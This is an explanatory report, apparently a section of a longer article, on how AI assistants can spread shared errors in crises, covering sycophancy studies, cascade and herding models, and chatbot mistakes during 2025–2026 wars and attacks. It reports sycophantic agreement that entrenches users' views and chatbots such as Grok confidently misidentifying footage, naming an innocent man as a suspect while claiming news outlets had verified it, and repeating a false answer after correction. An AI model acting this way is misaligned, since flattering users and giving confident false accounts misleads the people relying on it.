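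Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough value of π for real models, based on the test by Fanous and colleagues. That is probably too high for harmful agreement, because few cases in that test went from right to wrong. The simulated user also hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. The researchers designed the model to explain delusions that develop in long conversations. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. A resident asking about a fire may have only a few questions, but she may not need to be 99% sure before she acts. If she would leave home at 80%, a surplus of four misleading reports is enough.

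### Does agreeable advice make people more extreme?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic conversations in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. This difference is relative, so if people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60. On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the user in 51% of the cases where the human consensus did not.

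The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI in a live chat. Even one conversation with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. These effects persisted after the researchers controlled for demographics, familiarity with AI, the style of the reply, and whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person.

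Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them. Rathje and colleagues, whom Batista and Griffiths cite, found a similar preference and also found that people held more extreme attitudes after brief conversations with agreeable models. If developers tune their models on what users like, this preference influences training. A company that makes its assistant less agreeable also risks losing users to a competitor that hasn't done the same.

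In an experiment with 1,500 participants, however, the advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings even though it was measurably sycophantic.

The findings can be compatible, because a user can become less extreme than she was and still be more extreme than a neutral assistant would have left her. For example, if the balanced view is at 0 and the user is at 1, an assistant that shifts its answer by 0.3 of her lean will answer at 0.3. If she moves halfway towards that answer, she ends at 0.65, which is more moderate than where she started but more extreme than the 0.5 she would have reached with a neutral answer. Experimenters will therefore see moderation if they compare her with her earlier self, but harm if they compare her with users of a neutral assistant.

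This can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary GPT-5.1 left people in the number puzzle more confident than they began. The content of the replies probably matters too. Sequences that fit a guess give a person no reason to doubt it, whereas advice usually mentions some opposing considerations, which someone with a firm view is least likely to have thought about. The subject may also matter, because many of Cheng and colleagues' participants were discussing their own behaviour, which people have a motive to defend, and the model had only their side of the story.

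This suggests that when someone asks about a rumour, the tone of the answer is a poor guide to the harm it will do. "You're right to be worried, but the air monitors show normal readings" sounds agreeable but still gives a resident a reason to change her mind, while a blunter answer that lists only the alarming reports gives her none.

### When everyone leans the same way

When many users lean in the same direction, accommodating them pushes the assistant's answers to all of them toward the same error. The numbers below are illustrative. On this scale, 0 is what the evidence about the fire supports, 1 is complete belief in a cover-up, and −1 is an equally large mistake in the opposite direction. As before, the assistant shifts its answer by 0.3 times the user's lean and is otherwise accurate.

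The average shift is then 0.3 times the average lean. In calm times some users lean one way and some the other, so the average lean is about 0 and the shifts cancel out. If a crisis moves the average lean to 0.4, the average answer shifts by 0.12. In the table, individual leans have an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 around the average, and the number after each ± sign is the standard deviation of the average shift.

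| Number of users | Average shift in calm times | Average shift in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.015 | 0.12 ± 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.0015 | 0.12 ± 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 ± 0.00015 | 0.12 ± 0.00015 |

More users make the average more predictable, but they don't bring it any closer to 0.

Even a shift of 0.12 greatly changes how many people receive a seriously slanted answer. Suppose the answers' leans follow a bell curve, and an answer misleads people once it has shifted by more than 0.2. In calm times, about 9% of users get an answer that misleads in one direction and 9% get one that misleads in the other, so neighbours who compare answers have a fair chance of noticing. In the crisis, about 30% get an answer that leans too far towards the cover-up, and only 2% get one that leans too far the other way.

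The same reasoning gives an error correlation. If the average lean varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, the shifts that any two users receive have a correlation of 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.5²), or 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of sources, a million of these answers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. This would be true even if every user had a different assistant built by a different company, provided all the assistants accommodated users to the same degree. A test that used only neutrally worded questions would miss the problem, because a lean of 0 produces no shift.

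Real assistants will not follow such a simple rule. They probably hold firmer on well-documented facts than on questions with little evidence, so the problem would be worst in the first hours of a crisis. They also differ from one another, as Grok and Meta AI did in the Global Witness test. Reducing accommodation from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut the average shift in the crisis from 0.12 to 0.04. The average can also understate harm, since two camps of equal size with leans of 0.4 and −0.4 would produce an average shift of 0.

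The calculation also treats the average lean as fixed. If residents post the answers they receive, readers may lean further before they ask their own questions, which would shift the answers they get further too.

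## How can one error spread through a whole population?

A wrong answer can also spread from person to person. Residents see who is loading a car and read what their neighbours post, so a mistake an assistant gives to a few of them can reach many who never used it. In economic models, even sensible people may ignore their own evidence and copy a crowd that is wrong, although such errors are often easy to reverse. In experiments, language models followed the crowd more than people did when choosing songs, but less than finance professionals did when trading.

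### How an information cascade forms

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those before them. The version below follows *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that a person goes with her own evidence when the evidence as a whole is evenly balanced.

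Suppose the smoke from the burning plant is equally likely to be poisonous or harmless. Residents decide one after another whether to leave or stay. Each has one private clue, such as a smell or a view of the plume, that is correct 70% of the time. The clues are independent, and everyone sees what earlier residents did but not their clues.

1. The first resident has only her own clue, so she follows it.
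2. The second can infer the first one's clue from what she did. If his own clue agrees with hers, he does the same. If it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, his decision reveals his clue.
3. If the first two did the same thing, the third resident knows of two clues pointing one way and has at most one pointing the other. She copies them whatever her own clue suggests. If the first two did different things, their clues cancel out and she is in the same position as the first resident.
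4. Once the third resident is certain to copy, her decision tells the fourth nothing new. He faces the same two clues as she did, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him.

For each pair of residents, the probability that both clues are right is 0.7², or 0.49, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.3², or 0.09. The clues differ with probability 0.42, in which case the process starts again. If w is the probability that the crowd settles on the wrong answer, then w = 0.09 + 0.42w, which gives w = 0.09/0.58, or about 16%.

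On average, the crowd locks in after about three and a half people, and the chance that it still hasn't after ten is about 1%. A million residents could then repeat a mistake based on two people's clues. If they had pooled a hundred clues and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

### Why cascades are fragile

Two matching clues multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, so a follower who ignores her own clue is about 84% sure that the crowd is right. The thousandth follower should be no surer than the third, because nobody in between has added any evidence. Anyone whose own evidence is more than 84% accurate should therefore ignore the crowd. If an engineer stays while everyone else is leaving, and others know her test is 90% accurate, the next resident has reason to use his own clue again.

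A much weaker public announcement can still have this effect. Suppose the crowd has settled on the wrong answer and the authorities publish one piece of evidence against it, no more accurate than a single resident's clue. This evidence cancels one of the two clues behind the cascade. The next resident whose own clue points against the crowd then has equal evidence on both sides and follows that clue, so people start learning from one another again. In this model, the crowd then has a 59% chance of ending up right. Two such pieces of evidence raise the chance to 84%.

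This depends on followers realising how little evidence the crowd has. If someone sees a thousand people leaving and counts each one as a separate clue, she would need far stronger evidence to change her mind.

### Copying a crowd and asking the same source

A cascade can look just like the failures in the earlier sections, because both leave many people with the same wrong belief. But people who all privately ask one assistant can share an error without copying each other. Suppose residents rely entirely on an assistant that is right 70% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. They will all be wrong together 30% of the time. If they instead copied each other but started from independent clues, each right 70% of the time, the crowd would be wrong 16% of the time.

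Wrong cascades, in which people copy their neighbours' decisions, also need a different remedy from assistant errors. In a wrong cascade, about 70% of residents still have a clue pointing to the truth, so asking people what they saw themselves, rather than what they decided, would expose the mistake. Residents who asked only the assistant have no such evidence. Correcting the assistant helps those who ask it later, but does little for people copying their neighbours.

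The two problems can also combine. Begin and colleagues measured an error correlation of about 0.7 between copies of one small model. If the first two residents consult assistants with that correlation, and each answer is wrong 30% of the time, both answers will be wrong about 24% of the time (0.3² + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7), compared with 9% for independent clues. Later residents who assume that the first two checked separately will copy them just as readily.

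On the other hand, an assistant that improves people's private evidence makes wrong cascades rarer, provided its errors stay independent.

| Accuracy of each source | Crowd wrong if errors are independent and people copy | Crowd wrong if everyone gets the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 40% |
| 70% | 16% | 30% |
| 80% | 6% | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

If people replaced independent clues that are 70% accurate with one shared answer that is 80% accurate, each person would be better informed at first. But the whole crowd would be wrong more often, 20% of the time instead of 16%.

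Arghal and colleagues studied an AI that decides how informative each person's private clue will be. Even if the AI can't lie, select evidence or access more information than the public has, it can substantially raise or lower how well people do. An AI whose goal is to get everyone to take a particular action sometimes does best by making the clues vaguer. Once the crowd leans toward that action, a vague clue gives people little reason to choose differently. When the researchers had language models play both the AI and the public, the results broadly followed this pattern, with some departures.

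### Models that choose songs

The best-known experiment on copying is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants visited an online market where they could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. The researchers divided them among nine separate copies of the market, called worlds, which all began with no downloads. In eight worlds, participants could see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The ninth world hid these counts, so the researchers could measure which songs people liked without that influence. They ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in a random grid and once with a list that was sorted by downloads in the eight worlds.

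When participants could see the download counts, a few songs took a larger share of downloads, and the hits varied more from world to world. Listing songs by popularity strengthened both effects. An early lead could turn a fairly weak song into a hit. But the songs' own appeal still mattered, and a later reanalysis found that popularity moved closer to independent taste as choices accumulated.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They created 168,480 simulated listeners, each with an age, gender, country and taste in music. Every listener saw the titles of 48 new AI-generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had its own set of worlds: one without recommendation counts, eight with counts only, and eight with counts and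 a ranked list.

The models herded more than people on average. The researchers used a standard measure of the distance between two distributions to compare the songs' shares of recommendations with their shares in the independent world. The models' shares moved about nine times as far as people's when they saw only counts, and about four times as far with a ranked list.

The models differed greatly from one another, which the average does not show. The table shows how closely the songs' final popularity in ranked worlds matched their independent appeal, and how closely later choices matched those of the first 30 participants. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

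| Population | Match with independent appeal | Match with the first 30 choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the two weakest models tested, what the first 30 agents happened to choose almost completely determined what the rest recommended. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer than people did to how appealing the options were when judged independently. Across all 13 models, those that scored higher on a general index of ability moved less from their independent choices (rank correlation −0.85 in ranked worlds). Today's leading assistants are more capable than any of these models, so they may well herd less.

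The models were also worse than people at recovering. Human choices moved closer to independent taste between the first and second halves of the experiment in 15 of 16 worlds. Model choices sometimes moved closer and sometimes further away, and the average change with a ranked list was close to zero. More capable models did not always recover. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced herding but did not eliminate it, which suggests that popularity influenced choices partly by affecting which songs agents read.

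Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and recommended songs instead of downloading them. People also tended to choose from the top of a list even when its order was random, so some of their apparent copying may have been a response to position. If so, the true gap between people and models is larger than the measured one. A more basic difficulty is that choosing a song has no correct answer. An agent deciding what to recommend to others could reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what they like, but the number of people who share a rumour is much weaker evidence that it is true.

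### Models that trade

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found the opposite pattern. They gave four language models a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with finance professionals. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Traders saw the current price and all earlier trades, then stated, for each signal they might receive, whether they would buy, sell or do nothing.

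In the simpler version, the price already reflected what earlier trades revealed, so traders did best by following their own signals. The models followed theirs in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models never copied the majority against their own signal, while the professionals did so about 5% of the time.

In the other version, there was only a 15% chance that the asset's value had changed from 50. Traders with a signal knew it had changed, but whoever set the price did not, so the price moved too slowly and copying earlier traders could be profitable. The table gives the results Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026, including those from a further test in which they instructed the models to make optimal decisions.

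| Share of decisions | Professionals | Models | Models with instructions to decide optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, whichever it was | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Copied the majority, whatever the signal | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Copying would have been the best choice | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

The models avoided herding because they ignored useful evidence. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, without accounting for the earlier trades. The correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was best either way. Without special instructions, the models missed every such opportunity.

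Changing the instructions made the models copy in nearly half of their decisions and raised their average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15.0. Herding in these models therefore seems to depend heavily on what the developer or user asks for. Their independence was also fragile when red stood for good news and green for bad. The share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and a quarter went directly against it. The professionals did not herd much either, so the models had little room to do better.

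### Why the two experiments disagree

The tasks are a better explanation of the results than differences in ability. A trading model had a private signal of known accuracy and had to work out what earlier trades implied. In the song experiment, the count was easy to read, and a model had only its assigned tastes and the titles to weigh against it. Trading sessions also lasted only eight rounds, while each song world with counts had 720 agents, so an early lead had far longer to grow. Ability can't easily explain the results because weaker models herded more in the song experiment, and the trading experiment used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are older than most of those that chose songs.

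An assistant that searches social media for the most shared posts about a fire faces conditions more like those in the song experiment. Its conditions are closer to the trading experiment if it has air monitor readings and knows how reliable they are. Developers might reduce herding by giving a model evidence of known quality and leaving out popularity counts, but neither experiment tested this with rumours.

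Neither tested agents under pressure. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically that if AI agents defer to one another more under stress, their behaviour gains a common cause even when no outside shock hits them all. Their examples use illustrative parameters, so the result describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

### When an AI summarises what everyone believes

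Residents might also ask an assistant what people are saying. If the assistant learns from what residents write, and its answers influence what they write next, its later answers can repeat the effects of its earlier ones. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*.

Each person starts with one piece of evidence, as good as anyone else's, and gets no more. In every round, each person replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. Economists call this DeGroot learning. Unlike people in a cascade, they share their beliefs and not just their decisions, but they don't notice when the same evidence reaches them twice.

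The AI keeps a running summary, a, of what everyone believes. If m is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, the next summary is

ρa + (1 − ρ)m

The weights in m represent how much each group contributes to the AI's training data. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed, and a high ρ means slow updating. A person who relies on the AI to degree β then moves to

(1 − β) × (average belief of those she listens to) + β × a

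Under fairly mild conditions, everyone converges on a single belief. The researchers compare this belief with the plain average of all the starting evidence, which they call the efficient benchmark.

Suppose two equally large groups hear that the authorities are hiding deaths at the plant. At first group one believes the rumour (1) and group two does not (0), so the efficient answer is 0.5. Who listens to whom is given by a matrix, with one row for each group:

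[[0.9, 0.1], [0.4, 0.6]]

Members of group one give 90% of their attention to their own group and 10% to group two. Members of group two give 60% to their own group and 40% to group one. Without an AI, the groups' beliefs start at 1 and 0, move to 0.90 and 0.40, then to 0.85 and 0.60, and eventually meet at 0.80. Group one's evidence counts four times as much as group two's because group two listens to group one four times as much as group one listens to group two.

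Now let everyone rely on the AI to degree 0.2. Its opening summary is the weighted average of the two groups' starting beliefs.

| AI's weight on group one | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.85 |

When the AI weights the two groups equally, it brings the public closer to 0.5 because it gives group two's evidence more influence than the network does. When it puts 95% of the weight on group one, it makes the public more mistaken than it would have been without an AI.

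Fast updating limits both the benefit and the harm. Each result in the table is a weighted average of the AI's opening summary (0.5 or 0.95) and the 0.80 that the network would reach by itself. When updating is slow, the opening summary gets about 72% of the weight, because the AI keeps repeating it while people make up their minds. When updating is fast, it gets about 32%, because the AI soon replaces it with a summary of current beliefs, which the network is already pulling towards 0.80.

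### Why speed can still be a problem

In this example, any weight on group one below 80% improves on having no AI, at either speed. The main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues addresses a harder task, in which a developer has to choose weights that help in every plausible case without knowing exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. They prove that, for a majority and a minority that mostly listen to their own members, there is a critical updating speed. Essentially no choice of weights helps in every plausible case if the AI updates faster than this, but a range of weights does if it updates more slowly. In the proof, no weights help in every plausible case when ρ is 0.5 or less.

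A variation on the example shows how a choice that seems safe can fail. Here the AI gives group one 75% of the weight. If both groups rely on it to degree 0.2, it helps slightly at both speeds, with a consensus of 0.76 under slow updating and 0.78 under fast. If group one hardly uses it (0.1) and group two relies on it almost completely (0.9), slow updating still helps, with a consensus of 0.78, but fast updating gives 0.82, which is worse than having no AI. The people in group two, who doubted the rumour, have largely stopped listening to one another and instead hear a summary that comes mostly from believers. A slow AI keeps repeating its opening summary, in which their doubts had a quarter of the weight, while a fast one soon abandons that summary.

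Adjusting the weights does not reliably fix the problem. When both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the public more mistaken, and the harm grows as the groups become more separate. Favouring the minority can help, but when reliance on the AI is low, it helps only if the groups are moderately separate. It overcorrects if the groups mix freely, and groups that hardly mix have too little contact to keep the AI's summary in check.

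In the paper, the AI updates by training on what people write, which would normally take far longer than the first hours of a crisis. Live retrieval can pick up new information much faster, whether that is an official correction or posts that repeat the assistant's own mistake.

### One global summary or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones that each cover one topic. Suppose people living near the plant have good evidence about the smoke, while hospital staff elsewhere have good evidence about the number of dead. Each local AI learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. People then learn better about both topics than they would without AI.

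Replacing the local AIs with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same weights for every topic, so giving the residents more influence means giving the hospital staff less. On a scale where 1 means that the public learns nothing from the informed group, the errors on the two topics always add up to 1. With local AIs they add up to less than 1, so the global AI must have a larger error on at least one topic.

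This result applies less to real assistants than it seems to, because a general-purpose assistant can weigh its sources differently for each question. It can rely on a hospital for casualty figures and on an environmental agency for air quality. The model's uninformed people also start out believing 0 instead of saying that they don't know, which makes giving them any weight especially harmful. The narrower practical lesson is that an assistant that answers local questions from a general pool of opinion may give too little weight to the few people who know.

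### Agreeable assistants and social pressure

Chandra and colleagues' model of a belief spiral has only one user and one chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, add a social network. Each person's belief changes under three influences: an agreeable AI that reinforces it, pressure to conform to neighbours, and random noise. The AI's reinforcement can hold a person in a stable false belief, and conformity can then hold the whole network in that belief.

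The researchers added a few "teachers", well-connected people who ignore social pressure and move steadily towards the truth. In simulations of 1,000 people, the population stayed deluded without teachers but eventually recovered with them. A few fast teachers worked better than many slow ones when the teachers' share of social connections, multiplied by the speed at which they change their minds, was held fixed.

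That advice applies when the teachers start out about as mistaken as everyone else. The paper's formula implies the opposite advice if the teachers start closer to the truth than the public is when it tips back, so officials who already know the facts would do better to recruit many messengers. The results come entirely from equations and simulations, and Ghosh and colleagues did not fit any of the influences to data from real people.

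### Assumptions that nobody has tested

All these models depend on people influencing one another, but conversations with assistants are usually private. One user's wrong answer can influence others only if the user passes it on or acts on it where they can see. None of these studies measured how often people do either in an emergency. If they rarely do, a wrong answer will mostly affect the people who asked.

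The cascade model also assumes that people see others' decisions but not the reasons behind them. Real neighbours can ask each other how they know. If two answer "the chatbot told me", a third could realise that she has heard one piece of evidence, not two, though it is unknown whether frightened people make that adjustment.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, nobody learns anything new about the world after the first round, and everyone's reliance on the AI stays the same. Both assumptions probably exaggerate how long a mistake would last. During a crisis, officials publish new evidence that assistants can retrieve, and people may stop trusting an assistant after noticing an error. The researchers suggest extending the model to include several competing AIs and people who adjust their reliance. They leave open whether changing an AI's weights would shift real people's beliefs as the model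 predicts.

An experiment designed like Music Lab could settle some of this. Researchers could introduce the same false rumour into many separate online communities, give an assistant to only some of them, and compare how often communities with and without the assistant come to believe it.

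## What did chatbots say during recent wars and attacks?

Chatbots gave many false answers during the wars and attacks of 2025 and early 2026, most often when users asked whether a picture or video was real. People who asked the same question often got contradictory answers, so many of these errors reached only some of them. Few of the errors clearly happened because the chatbot was agreeing with the user. Most of the evidence concerns Grok, because anyone can read its replies on X.

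### One fake video and 312 answers

The most detailed record comes from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Since that March, X users had been able to tag Grok under any post and get a public reply. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US policy group, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June. Nearly 130,000 were about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

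An AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport in ruins drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it said it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking Grok about the video, and DFRLab counted 353 requests and 312 answers in all.

The post later received a community note, a correction that X shows once users who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Before the note, 31% of Grok's answers placed the damage in the video at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% placed it at a different airport. Some answers from the same minute contradicted each other. One attributed the damage to a Houthi missile strike on 4 May, according to Euronews (2025), while a later one identified the airport as Mehrabad in Tehran. Other answers claimed that the video showed the words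 "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although its only words were "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

The note was visible by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Grok began citing it at 2:40 and used it in 67 answers as evidence that the video was not authentic. Grok still called the footage real in some later answers.

Until the note appeared, the errors were scattered among users. If 34% of answers were wrong and each answer was independent, two people would both have been misled 12% of the time (0.34²). They would have received conflicting answers 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66), which would have warned them that something was wrong. A third of those who asked only once would still have believed in a strike that never happened.

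The note then caused the corrections to happen at the same time, just as a mistaken report at the top of the search results can cause many answers to be wrong at once. The note was right, but if it had been wrong, those 67 answers would probably have been wrong together.

Such help is rare and usually late. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% carried a visible note when the researchers checked, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

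Grok's answers could also be consistent without a note. On 13 June, a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The same account had earlier posted this as an April Fool's joke, but the new version drew more than four million views. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's answers and found that they consistently said the claim could not be verified. Grok may have been more consistent here than with video because a claim with no supporting reports gives a model little to interpret, whereas a video always contains details that it can interpret, correctly or not.

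Other chatbots also had trouble with images during this war. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports a small test by the US broadcaster NPR. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that an image was not from the current conflict, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude said it could not authenticate the material.

A month earlier, during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, users turned to a chatbot to verify claims and encountered more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*. DFRLab also mentions Grok's errors in that conflict but gives no count, so it is much weaker evidence than the airport video.

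### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. People asked chatbots whether he had survived and who had shot him. CBS News found a dozen cases in which Grok said Kirk was alive the day after his death, and ten posts in which it named the wrong suspect. The X account of Perplexity, an AI search engine, called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario". An AI summary in Google's search results wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for.

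One man Grok named was Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the time. *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025), by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, describes how users asked Grok whether a rumour about him was true. Grok replied that CNN, the New York Times and Fox News had verified it, but none of them had named him. Thousands of posts called him the culprit, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). The rumour was circulating before users asked about it, so it is unclear how many of those posts Grok's answers caused.

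Google's error had disappeared by the next morning. Grok eventually posted that it had named the wrong suspect, but by then the man's name and face had spread across X. Futurism reports that Grok began telling users Kirk was dead, then went back to saying he was alive.

Grok produced "enhanced" versions of FBI photographs of the suspect, and at least one public body, a sheriff's office in Utah, reposted a version that distorted his face and clothing. The office later added a warning that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. CBS News does not report any effect on the search for the gunman.

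### Real pictures called fake

In December 2025 attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A verified video showed a man named Ahmed al Ahmed taking a gun from one of the attackers. In a reply quoted in an AFP report in The Standard, Grok described it as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. Grok also attributed footage of another scene to a cyclone and corrected itself only after a user pressed it to look again.

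Some users also claimed that a wounded survivor of a shooting was a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim. As evidence, they shared an answer in which Grok called a real photograph of his bloodied face staged or fake.

Errors about photographs from Gaza had led to similar accusations. In August 2025 Grok said that an AFP picture of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza showed a child in Yemen in 2018. According to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?*, users accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had published the picture, of manipulation. When AFP tried Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, it also placed the girl in Yemen, so checking Grok's answer against Le Chat's would have falsely confirmed it.

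In June 2025, ChatGPT also told users that a real photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles was fake. People then accused California's governor of sharing a fabricated image, according to Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist quoted by Michigan Public.

### Denials that the United States had captured Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes both answers. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

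Wired blamed the age of the models' training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the underlying fault was inconsistency about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

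Every copy of a model has the same outdated knowledge, so if the software doesn't search the web when asked a certain type of question, nearly everyone who asks may receive the same denial at the same time. Asking each chatbot one question can't show how many people received that denial, but it does show that switching from ChatGPT to Claude would have helped in this case, which wasn't true of Grok and Le Chat.

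### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war continued until a ceasefire on 8 April. Mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million on the first day, from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to check any post.

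Many of the questions were about a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Asked where the footage came from, Grok said it showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026). RTÉ cites another answer that placed the footage in Kabul in 2021. Grok also said photographs of the victims' graves came from Jakarta, but gave other users a different explanation.

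Other users got correct answers about the same school. Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, had traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted three mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies on 27 February, 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. The total reached 560 by the ceasefire, in 17 languages. As with the community note in 2025, one reliable source was reaching many people through Grok. But ASL19 was counting mentions of its own service and did not measure how many of the answers were right, and 560 replies is a very small number compared with 1.8 million mentions of Grok in a day.

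Correcting a chatbot did not always change its answer. Grok said that a real video of fires along a boulevard in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in California. Users added notes to Grok's reply and supplied footage of the California fire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer in line with the community note, but Grok repeated that the video was from California.

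On 8 March an account posted a video of a burning building in Glasgow and claimed that it was in Tel Aviv. Grok agreed with the caption. When another user asked about a real photograph of the same fire, Grok repeatedly said it was AI-generated. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes both errors in *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), published the next day. By then Grok had acknowledged its mistake about the video.

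Chatbots also mistook fake footage for real footage. According to UNB, BBC Verify found that Grok had several times called an AI-generated clip real, and the clip had appeared in more than 300 posts. ASL19 reports that users took such answers as confirmation and shared them, but does not say how many did so.

### Full Fact's tests

Reporters tend to notice a chatbot's answer when it is strikingly wrong, so these cases can't show how common errors are. Full Fact tested chatbots more systematically. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

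In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. They did not say how many questions they had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. Most of the claims concerned British news, but at least six were about Israel or Iran. The table shows how many of the 33 claims on Full Fact's pre-publication list each system got wrong.

| System | Claims it got wrong |
|---|---|
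| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Twenty-seven of the 33 claims involved pictures or video. Systems from at least two companies were wrong on 15 of them, and they made the same mistake on 12 of those 15. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted that a fabricated image of people forming a human chain at a power station in Iran was genuine.

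Some of this overlap is unavoidable, so it is weaker evidence of correlated failure between companies than it looks. In seven of the 12 cases, the systems called a fake picture or video real, and two systems that get a real-or-fake question wrong must give the same wrong answer. The other five cases are more informative because the systems chose the same false place or event. They may well have taken it from the posts they were asked about, in which case the common cause was a false caption.

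Publishing a fact check fixed some errors but not others. Every system that had said a fake picture of an aeroplane window was real corrected itself, but two Gemini models kept saying that an AI-generated image of Earth from space was real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor of New York.

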